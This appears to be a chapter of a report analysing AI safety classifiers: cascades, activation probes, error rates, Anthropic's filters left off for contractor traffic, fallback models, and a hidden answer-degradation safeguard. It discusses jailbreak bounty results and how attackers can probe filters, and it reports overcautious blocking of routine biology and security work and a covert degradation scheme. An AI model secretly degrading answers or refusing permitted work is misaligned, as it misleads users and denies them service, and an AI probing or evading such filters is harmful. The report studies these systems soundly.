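### Screening cheaply, then checking carefully

A cascade reduces this cost. A cheap classifier reads everything, and a more accurate one reads only what the cheap one finds suspicious. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each classifier on all traffic, and e is the share of traffic that the cheap classifier escalates, then the total cost is

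c₁ + e × c₂.

In the team's cascade, a small classifier checked all traffic and escalated about 10% of it to a more accurate classifier about three times its size. If compute is proportional to size, the cascade needs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the accurate classifier on everything, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. Together with newer models and faster software, the cascade cut the compute used for checking to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier needed.

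The cascade also changes what each threshold has to achieve. A service blocks an answer only if both classifiers object to it, so the false-positive rate is

f = f₁ × f₂,

where f₁ is the share of harmless exchanges that the cheap classifier escalates and f₂ is the share of those that the accurate classifier then flags. The cheap classifier can raise plenty of false alarms because users never notice them. Misses behave in the opposite way. A harmful exchange gets through if either classifier misses it, so

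m = m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂,

where m₂ is the accurate classifier's miss rate on the harmful exchanges it receives. If m₁ is 2% and m₂ is 5%, the cascade misses 6.9%. The accurate classifier can never recover what the cheap one let go, which is why the team set the cheap classifier's threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of the attacks in its internal collections.

The loss can be much bigger than in this example. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), discussed by thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives figures for a different two-stage monitor, which looks for misbehaviour by AI agents working inside the company. The later stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also discarded most of the true positives. That monitor needs a far stricter final stage than an automatic filter because researchers can read only about 50 cases a week by hand. Even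 so, a cascade's low false-positive rate does not show how many true positives it misses.

### Replacing the screen with a probe

Since the cheap classifier was responsible for 77% of the cascade's cost, the obvious saving was to find something cheaper still. Cunningham and colleagues used a probe, which reads numbers that the generator has computed anyway. At each token it calculates

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b),

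where a is the list of the generator's internal activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

Probes need very little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

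The probe performed surprisingly well for how little compute it used. With each classifier's threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, it missed fewer of the team's recorded jailbreaks than the cascade's low-compute classifier and nearly matched the more accurate one. Probes that read only some of the generator's layers did worse than those that read all of them. The probe's one clear drawback was that it flagged more benign scientific requests.

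In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on both scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier),

where each z is a score before its conversion into a probability. Suppose the probe's score is 2, which on its own means an 88% probability of harm, and the classifier's is −4, which means 2%. The combined score is −0.7, or 33%. The classifier can therefore overrule a mildly suspicious probe, but a very confident probe can outvote the classifier.

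The formula predicts a roughly eightfold reduction in total compute, from 0.43 to 0.055, because the probe uses almost no compute and escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The reported reduction is also eightfold.

### The four systems compared

The table gives the results for each design. Computation is relative to the older design's checking cost, not to the cost of the generator.

| System | Computation | Production queries refused | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
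|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers, rebuilt | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Anthropic puts the final system's computation at about 1% of the generator's when the generator is Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. The percentage depends on the generator. Opus 4 is a large model, and the same Haiku-sized classifier would add a larger percentage to the computation of a smaller one.

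The evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks in the last column, because the counts are so small. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. But if the final system were as vulnerable as the exchange classifier and the cascade, testers would find one vulnerability or none in 198,000 queries about half the time. There is stronger evidence that exchange classifiers in general are more robust than the older design. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If the newer systems and the older design were equally vulnerable, a difference that large in the newer systems' favour would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

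The conditions also changed between campaigns. The team raised the top reward, replaced half of the questions and gave testers more guidance for the last two systems. The older design guarded a different model from the others. Expert testers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade that the programme missed, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

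The final system refused about 40% more queries than the two-stage cascade, a difference of 14 queries in 100,000. At rates this low, a developer may well accept the extra refusals for a system that costs an eighth as much to run. But the reductions in cost and refusals came from different changes. Refusals fell with the exchange classifier and rose again with the probe. The probe's false alarms on scientific requests could explain the rise, but the systems also ran at different times and on different traffic, which could explain it too.

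### Why a probe and a classifier make different mistakes

Combining the probe with the external classifier stopped more jailbreaks than either did alone. Combining two external classifiers, which takes more compute, helped only modestly. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this difference to how closely the scores agree. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the two external classifiers ranked the exchanges more similarly than the probe and the external classifier did.

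A little statistics shows why agreement matters. Suppose two scores have random errors of the same typical size, with a correlation of ρ between them. The variance of the error in their average, as a fraction of the variance for one score alone, is

(1 + ρ)/2.

At a correlation of 0.9, averaging removes only 5% of the variance. At 0.5, it removes 25%.

The two external classifiers are both Anthropic language models trained on the same examples, and both read only the text, so if one misses a harmful passage, the other probably will too. The probe was trained on the same kind of examples, but it reads the generator's activations. To answer a disguised request, the generator has to work out what the request means, and its activations may show some trace of that even if the text looks harmless. Anthropic also argues that it is much harder for an attacker to control a model's internal states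 than its output.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. The two external classifiers are closely related, so a classifier from another developer might have complemented them just as well as the probe did. The team also chose the weights for each combination on the same jailbreaks it used to compare them, which makes every combination look slightly better than it is. The correlations come only from jailbreak attempts, so they concern the miss rate m, and the probe and the classifier may still raise false alarms on much the same harmless requests.

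### How the refusal figures fit together

The published refusal rates for these systems look contradictory because they measure different things. The original paper reports an increase of 0.38 percentage points. The 2026 paper describes the same result as a refusal rate of 0.38%, but its comparison lists 0.073% for the older design.

| Figure | What it counts | Content the classifiers target | Traffic |
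|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 points | Rise in refused conversations compared with the same model without classifiers | Chemical weapons | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
| 1.74% | False positives | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Claude.ai |
| 0.073% | Queries refused | Same four | First week of the rebuilt older design in production |
| 0.05% | Queries flagged | Same four | Claude Sonnet 4.5, December 2025 |

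The 0.38 figure is the increase in the refusal rate, in percentage points, and equals 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The total refusal rate in that test was higher because it also includes the model's own refusals. Calling the increase a refusal rate is a small error, but it makes the figure look like the same kind of measurement as the later ones.

The 1.74% comes from Sharma and colleagues, who trained the improved classifiers on a constitution covering all four kinds of weapon as well as on the one for chemical weapons. It is the closest match in subject matter to the rebuilt system's 0.073%, but is 24 times as high. Most of that gap probably comes from the thresholds. The team allowed up to 5% false positives on single-question WildChat conversations in 2025, but in 2026 it set the thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of WildChat.

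The earlier figure is also per conversation, while the later ones are per query. A conversation can contain many queries, so at 0.05% per query, up to 0.25% of five-query conversations would include a flag.

Anthropic says refusals fell by 87% between the generations, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but these two rates aren't directly comparable. The fall is 32% when measured against the rebuilt older design. Either way, refusals are now rare on ordinary traffic.

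The 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which a new system typically scores live traffic without acting on it. Out of a million queries, the probe would have escalated about 55,000, and the combined score would have flagged about 500. The combined score would therefore have cleared more than 99% of the exchanges the probe escalated.

Those 500 flags include any that were correct, so the false-positive rate f can't be much above 0.05%. It could be lower, but not necessarily by much. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught every one, four fifths of its flags would still be mistakes. The live figures don't include the miss rate, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges passed unflagged.

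### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI also runs a cascade, but its first stage checks content for a topic, whereas Anthropic's is trained to spot jailbreak attempts. The GPT-5 system card, as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, describes a fast classifier that determines whether content is related to biology. Only content that matches goes on to a second check, which uses more compute.

A subject is easier to define than harm, so a topical classifier is easier to train and test. It also escalates every harmless conversation about biology, which takes more compute but doesn't affect users as long as the later check clears them. All of the later check's mistakes therefore fall within one subject. If 3% of a service's traffic is about biology and the system wrongly blocks 0.05% of all traffic, it wrongly blocks about 1.7% of biology traffic. The same calculation applies to any filter that targets one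 field, including Anthropic's.

OpenAI has extended these safeguards over time. It treated GPT-5's reasoning model as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the level that activates extra protection. OpenAI called this a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes its first general-purpose model with equivalent protection for cybersecurity. By July, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), both protections covered all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest.

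Each additional subject that a system filters adds false positives. If separate filters for biology and cybersecurity each block 0.05% of harmless traffic, together they block up to 0.1%, and the total is close to 0.1% if few conversations concern both subjects.

GPT-5.6 also changed how the models and classifiers work together. According to NeuralTrust, which sells AI security, the two larger models, Sol and Terra, have classifiers that read the generator's activations while it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check determines whether to block the answer or let it resume. A topical classifier, which now covers biology and cybersecurity, also screens every conversation and passes suspicious content to a model trained to reason about safety.

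OpenAI and Anthropic thus use a similar two-stage design. The first check reads the model's activations and takes little compute, and the second takes more. As in the video experiments by Cao and colleagues, a false alarm from the first check no longer ends the output. The user waits briefly, but still loses the answer if the second check is also wrong.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* provides some outside evidence of how the whole system behaves. On a test with benign, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts, Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts and refused 66% of the high-risk ones. If a refusal counts as a flag, the false-positive rate is 1% and the miss rate is 34%. The best models on this test refuse over 90% of high-risk prompts by combining trained refusals with filters.

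Wintermute and colleagues found that OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of routine biology tasks with GPT-5.5, far more than SecureBio's 1%, but the two tests were quite different. SecureBio used single prompts chosen to be clearly safe, whereas Wintermute's team gave agents whole research tasks with data files and many steps, and each step could trigger a flag. The models were also different, and a pre-release test may not match the service that customers later use. A biologist who asks an occasional question may find the filter less of a nuisance than one who runs an agent all day.

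### Filters that the customer sets

Cloud platforms let the businesses that build on them partly decide what gets blocked. In 2025, Google's Gemini API had adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. It rated the probability that a text was harmful as negligible, low, medium or high, and the developer chose the level at which to block. Some material, such as content that endangers children, was blocked at every setting. Microsoft's Azure filters rated the severity of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in a text. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails used the classifier's confidence, so the "low" setting blocked only text classified as harmful with high confidence.

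A filter can make opposite decisions depending on whether it blocks by the probability of a violation or by the severity of the harm. A playground insult may be almost certain to count as harassment but do little damage, while a passage with a one-in-five chance of being usable instructions for a weapon could do very severe harm. Filtering by probability blocks the insult and passes the passage, while filtering by severity does the reverse, as long as the filter detects that the passage might be weapon instructions.

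When filters are adjustable, no single f or m describes the product. A children's homework service and a publisher of crime fiction can use the same generator and classifier with different filter settings, and their users will receive very different mixes of answers. An error rate from the platform or a benchmark score for the model would be meaningful only for a named setting.

Azure and Bedrock also let customers choose whether to hold streamed text until the filter has checked it or send it immediately and check it afterwards. A business that mostly notices delay will tend to send it immediately.

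### When the filter isn't running

Every error rate so far assumes that the classifier sees the traffic. If a share s of harmful exchanges never reaches the classifier, the system's overall miss rate is

s + (1 − s)m.

With m at 5% and s at 10%, the system misses 14.5%. Improving the classifier until m is 1% lowers this only to 10.9%, because most of the misses come from unchecked traffic.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its Risk Report that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these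 people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

The cause was a flag intended for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic plans for. The company acknowledged that someone with bad intentions could probably have been hired.

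According to Constantin, Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in the period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate testing. The small remainder is only partly reassuring, because the review depended on the judgement of another model, which can also miss cases, and a careful attacker would have tried to look like an ordinary contractor.

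The missing logs are arguably worse than the missing blocks. In its report on the safeguards it introduced in 2025, Anthropic lists several layers around the real-time classifiers, including offline monitoring, access controls and rapid response to new attacks. These layers protect well if they fail separately. Here the infrastructure made errors correlated again, because one flag disabled both the blocking and the logs that would have shown reviewers what the blocking had missed. The access controls, meanwhile, depended on vendors who weren't equipped for the job.

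Smaller faults had already shown that a classifier's protection depends on the software around it. During the 2025 testing programme, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues found a bug. The output classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but the system delivered up to 128 more tokens afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues later listed infrastructure reliability among the main lessons from their deployments, because bugs can be as useful to an attacker as a jailbreak.

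thezvi considers the likelihood of other, similar mistakes the main worry, and thinks that someone who claims to have got around the classifiers may well have gone literally around them. That seems right, given how long this gap lasted. It ran through the whole of December 2025, the month in which Anthropic measured its 0.05% flag rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measurement was of production traffic, and the contractors' conversations weren't part of it.

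## What does the user get when an answer is blocked?

When a classifier flags a request or an answer, the service can refuse, generate a new answer, switch to a weaker model, or secretly degrade the answer. The choice determines how much a false alarm harms the user, whether the user notices it, and how much an attacker can learn about the classifier.

### Four responses compared

| Response | What the user receives | What the user knows | What an attacker learns |
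|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A stock message | That the service blocked something, and sometimes why | That the request or answer crossed the threshold |
| Redraw | Another answer from the same model | Usually nothing | Very little |
| Fallback | An answer from a weaker model | That the model changed, if there is a notice | The same as from a refusal, if there is a notice |
| Hidden degradation | A deliberately worse answer | Nothing | Little, without many comparisons |

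When a false alarm leads to a refusal, the user gets no answer. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, tried to use Anthropic's models while responding to a hack. The models refused, and the company turned to an open Chinese model.

Users lose less from a false alarm when the service falls back to a weaker model instead of refusing. Suppose an answer from the stronger model is worth 100 points to a user, an answer from the weaker one is worth 85, and a refusal is worth nothing. The user then loses 100 points from a false alarm if the service refuses, but only 15 if it falls back. With fallback, a classifier could produce nearly seven times as many false alarms for the same total loss, which makes very broad classifiers easier to justify.

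The drawback of falling back to a weaker model is that attackers also get an answer, as good as that model can write. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 made no progress on test cyberattack tasks when flagged requests were blocked outright. When those requests went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, performance was about the same as Opus 4.8's.

An attacker can also tell from any visible response whether an attempt crossed the filter's threshold. Ten yes-or-no results can in principle distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so an attacker can learn a lot about what a filter blocks by trying repeatedly. If the system redraws the answer instead, the attacker learns much less, because they see only a normal answer that took a little longer.

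### Fallback as a mixture of two models

Let q(x) be the probability that the answer to request x comes from the weaker model. The user then receives answer y with probability

p(y | x) = [1 − q(x)] × p_strong(y | x) + q(x) × p_weak(y | x),

where p_strong is the stronger model's distribution after filtering and p_weak is the weaker model's.

If the classifier reads only the request, q(x) is normally 0 or 1, because the same request gets the same score every time. If it reads the finished answer, q(x) is 1 − Z, the chance that one draw fails. Fallback doesn't make the stronger model's passing answers more common, because the weaker model's answers replace the flagged ones. Suppose Z is 0.5 and the stronger model writes a particular acceptable answer 2% of the time. With fallback, 2% of users still get that answer from the stronger model, whereas redrawing until an answer passes would raise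 the figure to 4%.

The average of q over all traffic is a poor guide for users with unusual requests. Suppose 96% of users do everyday work and see a fallback in 1% of their sessions, while the other 4% are biologists and security engineers who see a fallback in 90% of theirs. If everyone has the same number of sessions, the average is 4.6%. The provider can truthfully announce that more than 95% of sessions involve no fallback, even though the biologists and security engineers see one in most of their sessions.

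The stronger model's average lead also understates the total loss in quality if that lead is largest on the flagged topics. Suppose its answers are 5 points better in ordinary sessions and 40 points better in the 5% of sessions that fall back to the weaker model. Its average lead is 6.75 points, and multiplying that by 5% gives an estimated loss of about 0.3 points per session. The actual loss is 5% of 40, or 2 points per session. A gap like this is plausible because developers put the strictest filters on the subjects where a new model can do things that older ones can't.

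### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's output to train another). Flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, and users of Anthropic's apps saw a notice each time. Claude Mythos 5, released the same day, is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and it went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

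In the launch announcement, Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in those sessions. It also said that it had tuned the safeguards cautiously to release the model sooner, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

For biologists, q was close to 1. The announcement said that "most" biology and chemistry requests would fall back. Anthropic's developer guide, published the same day, said that all requests related to biology and cybersecurity would fall back. In August, the company said its launch setting had blocked almost all biology queries.

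Programmers could also see a fallback rate far above the average. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety refusal, and Opus 4.8 took over from that point.

### A safeguard that users couldn't see

A fourth safeguard covered the development of frontier language models. The original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), gives three examples: building systems for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), building infrastructure for training across many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards.

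This was the covert safeguard mentioned earlier. Anthropic listed three possible methods for weakening the answers:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers added to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of weights.

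All of these change which answers the generator is likely to produce instead of removing answers afterward, so none is a filter in the usual sense. They can also have side effects. Early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning and what Anthropic called apparent distress, but Anthropic found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched.

Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect roughly 30% of their requests. They probably sent much more than average, so the share would be smaller, but still far above 0.03%.

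Objections began within hours of the launch. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, even if they frustrated people, but he objected to misleading users. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned", and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier to send the affected requests to a weaker model as well.

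Others objected to the restriction itself. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, as saying that Anthropic would increase the imbalance of power by continuing to use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that medical scientists would get worse help with the AI part of their work.

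On 10 June, a day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, it explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target, which let the company ship quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 and users would see a notice, an arrangement described in the system card revised on 11 June.

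The argument for secrecy has some merit because degradation is harder to detect than a visible block, which a single request can reveal. Suppose degradation lowers the share of coding tasks that a model completes from 80% to 60%. An attacker would need to try about 80 tasks with the safeguard active and 80 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a conventional statistical test. But Anthropic had published the existence and rough scope of the safeguard, so a rival laboratory knew what to test for, and 160 tasks is not many for a company that trains frontier models.

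Secrecy also made it harder to check whether false positives really were rare, because Anthropic relies partly on users to report wrongly blocked requests, and users can't report a block they don't know about. Nor could an affected organisation easily work around the problem. If the safeguard degraded 30% of the organisation's requests, and all of the degraded answers and 5% of the others were poor, about nine in ten poor answers would come from the safeguard. But the engineers wouldn't know which ones, and might spend days looking for mistakes in their own code.

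In the mixture formula, hidden degradation has the same form as fallback, with the weakened model's distribution replacing p_weak. Telling users that a weaker model answered lets them trust the answer less, ask another model, or complain, though it doesn't improve the answer.

The reversal addressed Lambert's main objection, though he wrote that it didn't fully restore trust. It didn't address the objections of those who opposed the restriction itself, including Willison, who wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. It may also have made things worse for other users, because Anthropic warned that they might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

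### The August biology update

Anthropic said that a new cyber classifier in July flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. But on 7 August, it announced that it had rewritten its biology classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

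People who asked about symptoms, lab results or school biology gained the most. Requests in areas that Anthropic considers dual-use, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, still fell back to another model, which was now the newer Opus 5. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. q may have dropped from nearly 1 to nearly 0 for a patient trying to understand a blood test, but it probably hardly changed for a virologist.

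The 85% figure measures the drop in fallbacks, so it doesn't measure how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Suppose 20 of 10,000 biology requests are harmful, and the old classifier flagged 9,000 requests, including all 20. After an 85% reduction, the new one flags 1,350. Those could include all 20 harmful requests or only 10, because harmful requests are too rare to affect the total much.

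Anthropic also said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. But it gave no miss rate, and "generally" could describe a classifier that catches 99% of such content or one that catches 85%. Better training can reduce both false alarms and misses, so the large fall in fallbacks doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more than the old one.

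### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

By the autumn, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, followed the same rules. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists four areas that can trigger a fallback to another model: offensive cybersecurity, a large fraction of dual-use biology, distillation, and a narrow set of tasks in frontier model development. Opus 5 handles flagged requests in biology, chemistry and the life sciences, and the older Opus 4.8 handles those in offensive cybersecurity.

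The classifiers check everything the model reads, including web search results, files and its memory of earlier conversations. A user who asks for a summary of a folder may therefore lose access to Fable because of one document in that folder.

After a fallback, the app keeps using Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If each message in a 20-message conversation has an independent 2% chance of triggering a flag and the user never switches back, Opus answers about 19% of the messages on average. Switching back may not help, because the flagged text is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again.

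Users can turn off automatic switching. A block then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or choose a weaker model themselves.

Users may also be charged for a blocked request. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that it blocked before the model had written anything. It now charges for them if the biology, distillation or frontier-development classifier blocked them, and charges separately for the Opus answer. The company says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks, and that its false-positive rates were lowest in these categories as of September 2026. Charging makes it more expensive to probe the filter, but a toxicologist whose harmless question is blocked by mistake is charged too.

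Anthropic's cheaper models now also use fallback. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 pass some offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. They block attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, with no fallback.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement as in June: both share one underlying model, Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations can apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme. A biologist whose employer qualifies can therefore avoid having most of these requests diverted, but one who works alone probably can't.

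### What software receives

Many people use these models through other companies' software, which sends requests to a programming interface (API). The software must detect a block before it can report it.

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) reports that, at launch, Anthropic's API responded to a blocked request with status code 200, the web's standard code for success. A separate field gave "refusal" as the reason the answer had stopped. Another field could name the category, such as cybersecurity or biology, to distinguish a classifier's block from the model's own refusal, but this field was sometimes empty.

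Suppose a company uses Fable 5 to summarise 10,000 medical abstracts, and its program checks only for error codes. The program would treat blocked requests as successes and might save empty summaries. Most of these would be for abstracts on subjects such as pathogens and toxins, so any analysis of the summaries would underrepresent those subjects.

In the API, fallback is off by default, and the developer has to turn it on in every request. Bricken and colleagues warn that retry buttons and similar features often build their own requests and can leave the setting out. As in the apps, sending a blocked request to Fable again triggers another block.

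When fallback is on, the response names the model that answered. A program that records only the model it requested will attribute Opus's answers to Fable, which matters to anyone comparing the two, including people who run benchmarks. Checking for the marker left by a switch can also miss some cases, because after one fallback, later requests in the conversation may go straight to Opus, and those responses contain no marker. The list of models in the usage data is the reliable record.

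When a classifier blocks an answer partway through streaming, the API keeps what Fable has written and Opus continues from there. The probability of the complete text is Fable's probability for the first part times Opus's probability for the rest given that first part, so the text follows neither model's own distribution. When several agents work on one job, only the blocked agent switches to Opus, so two models of different ability may write parts of the same program.

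For some cyber blocks, OpenAI's API instead returns the error code "cyber_policy", according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. A program with ordinary error handling should notice the error, although it can arrive partway through a stream. Repeated suspicious activity can also lead OpenAI to suspend access to the model. If a business hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, one user's activity can lead to a suspension for the whole organisation.

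### Partial answers and rerouting at OpenAI

Fallback gives the user a complete answer from a weaker model, whereas OpenAI's safe-completion training aims for a partial answer from the stronger model. This training rewards safe answers for being helpful, and it can also reward a refusal if the model explains why it refused and offers safe alternatives.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the electrical specifications needed to set off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's older model, o3, treated the request as harmless and calculated them. GPT-5 declined to give figures, but it pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit template without numbers. OpenAI found GPT-5 both safer and more helpful than o3 overall, with less severe mistakes. It reports that controlled experiments also favoured safe-completion training,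 which matters because a newer model might be better for other reasons.

A partial answer gives a licensed fireworks technician the general explanation but not the numbers, so the technician might prefer a weaker model that supplied them. When the general explanation is most of what the user needs, the partial answer is probably better. It also arrives as ordinary text, with no code for software to check, so someone has to read it to see what is missing.

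OpenAI has also rerouted requests to a less capable model. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's most cyber-capable reasoning model so far. When classifiers detected what looked like suspicious cyber activity, OpenAI sent the request to GPT-5.2 instead, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026). After repeated flags, it could reroute every request from an account.

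In April, Vaughan listed a notice in the product and the model name in the response data as two signs of a switch to another model. In February, users in the forum thread *Ask HN* had found GPT-5.2 in the response data and were asking whether requests were being rerouted without notice. One user had already completed OpenAI's verification but was still rerouted. The thread is anecdotal, but it suggests that the notice was missing at first or easy to overlook.

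With GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave users more control over switching models. In June, its help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* said that users whose requests were held for a second check could wait or retry with Luna, the least capable GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI said this control would never switch models without telling the user. By late July, the page no longer mentioned the retry option.

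In the June version, an account with many recent flags could face extra checks on every request to the two larger models. A security engineer might then wait longer even for help with a holiday itinerary. But an attacker learns less from the delay, because earlier requests may have caused it rather than the current one.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, applies a similar idea inside the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, so two people can send the same question and get different results. Flagged users can see the refusal, but the overview doesn't mention telling them that a stricter standard applies to them. Someone flagged by mistake may therefore conclude that Astra refuses the question for everyone.

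## Whose legitimate requests are blocked most?

If a classifier blocks one of a person's harmless requests, it will probably block others, because its mistakes depend on subject, wording and writing style, which most people change little between requests. Biologists and security professionals, for example, do work that resembles what developers want to stop. When filters for hateful language make mistakes, they tend to block people who write about the groups that hate speech attacks, and who often belong to those groups themselves.

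### Why the mistakes cluster

A classifier learns from labelled examples which features of a text go with harm. Some of these features are harmful in themselves, while others just appear in the same texts. For example, *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) reports that in HateXplain, a dataset of short posts labelled for hate speech, 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for minority groups had the label "hate speech". A classifier that flagged all of those sentences would be right 85% of the time, but it would also flag every harmless one. Real classifiers use more information than a single word, but keeping part of the association can still make them more accurate on such data.

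Suppose a service has 10,000 users who each send ten harmless requests a week. Most of them do everyday work, and 100 study viruses.

| | Everyday users | Virus researchers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| False-positive rate (f) | 0.2% | 30% | 0.5% |
| Harmless requests blocked per week | 198 | 300 | 498 |
| Users with at least one block per week | 2% | 97% | 3% |

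The last row assumes that blocks are independent. The researchers make up 1% of users but receive 60% of mistaken blocks. If the developer halves the rate of mistaken blocks for everyday users, the overall rate drops from 0.5% to 0.4%, but the researchers' rate stays the same.

Raising the threshold would help the researchers but let through more harmful answers on the subject that worries the developer most. The developer could instead train the classifier on more harmless text about viruses, as Anthropic did in August for medical questions and school biology, or find out who is asking.

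### What detoxification did in 2021

Welbl and colleagues measured the problem when developers were mainly worried about toxic language. They trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text, each time removing more documents based on toxicity scores from Perspective API, a service from Google's sister company Jigsaw. The strictest version kept only 22% of the documents. They then compared the models' loss per token on different kinds of text. A higher loss means the model is less likely to write such text.

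The unfiltered model had nearly the same loss on sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412). Filtering raised both losses, but raised the one for women more. The unfiltered model also predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans better than those about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68), but filtering raised the loss for Hispanic Americans more than for any other ethnic group. Tweets in African-American English already had a higher loss than tweets in the dialect that the study calls White Aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap. Only 0.07% of the original training documents were in African-American English, so the model had little of it to learn from even before filtering.

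All of these results come from filtering the training data, which removes knowledge from the model, whereas an output filter leaves that knowledge in place. When the team tried best-of-K instead, the loss rose by 0.09 to 0.13 for every group, a small and fairly even effect. But, as explained earlier, a filter can still be biased even if it raises the loss per token only slightly.

The team also asked people to rate 300 texts from each version of the model, with at least three raters per text. Average human and automatic toxicity scores both fell, so the interventions did reduce toxicity. But among texts that Perspective scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic ones than the scores implied, and the discrepancy grew as the interventions got stronger. After the strongest interventions, most of the texts that Perspective rated as probably toxic were harmless.

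When harm is rare, most flags tend to be mistakes, and these mistakes were not spread evenly. Among the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay".

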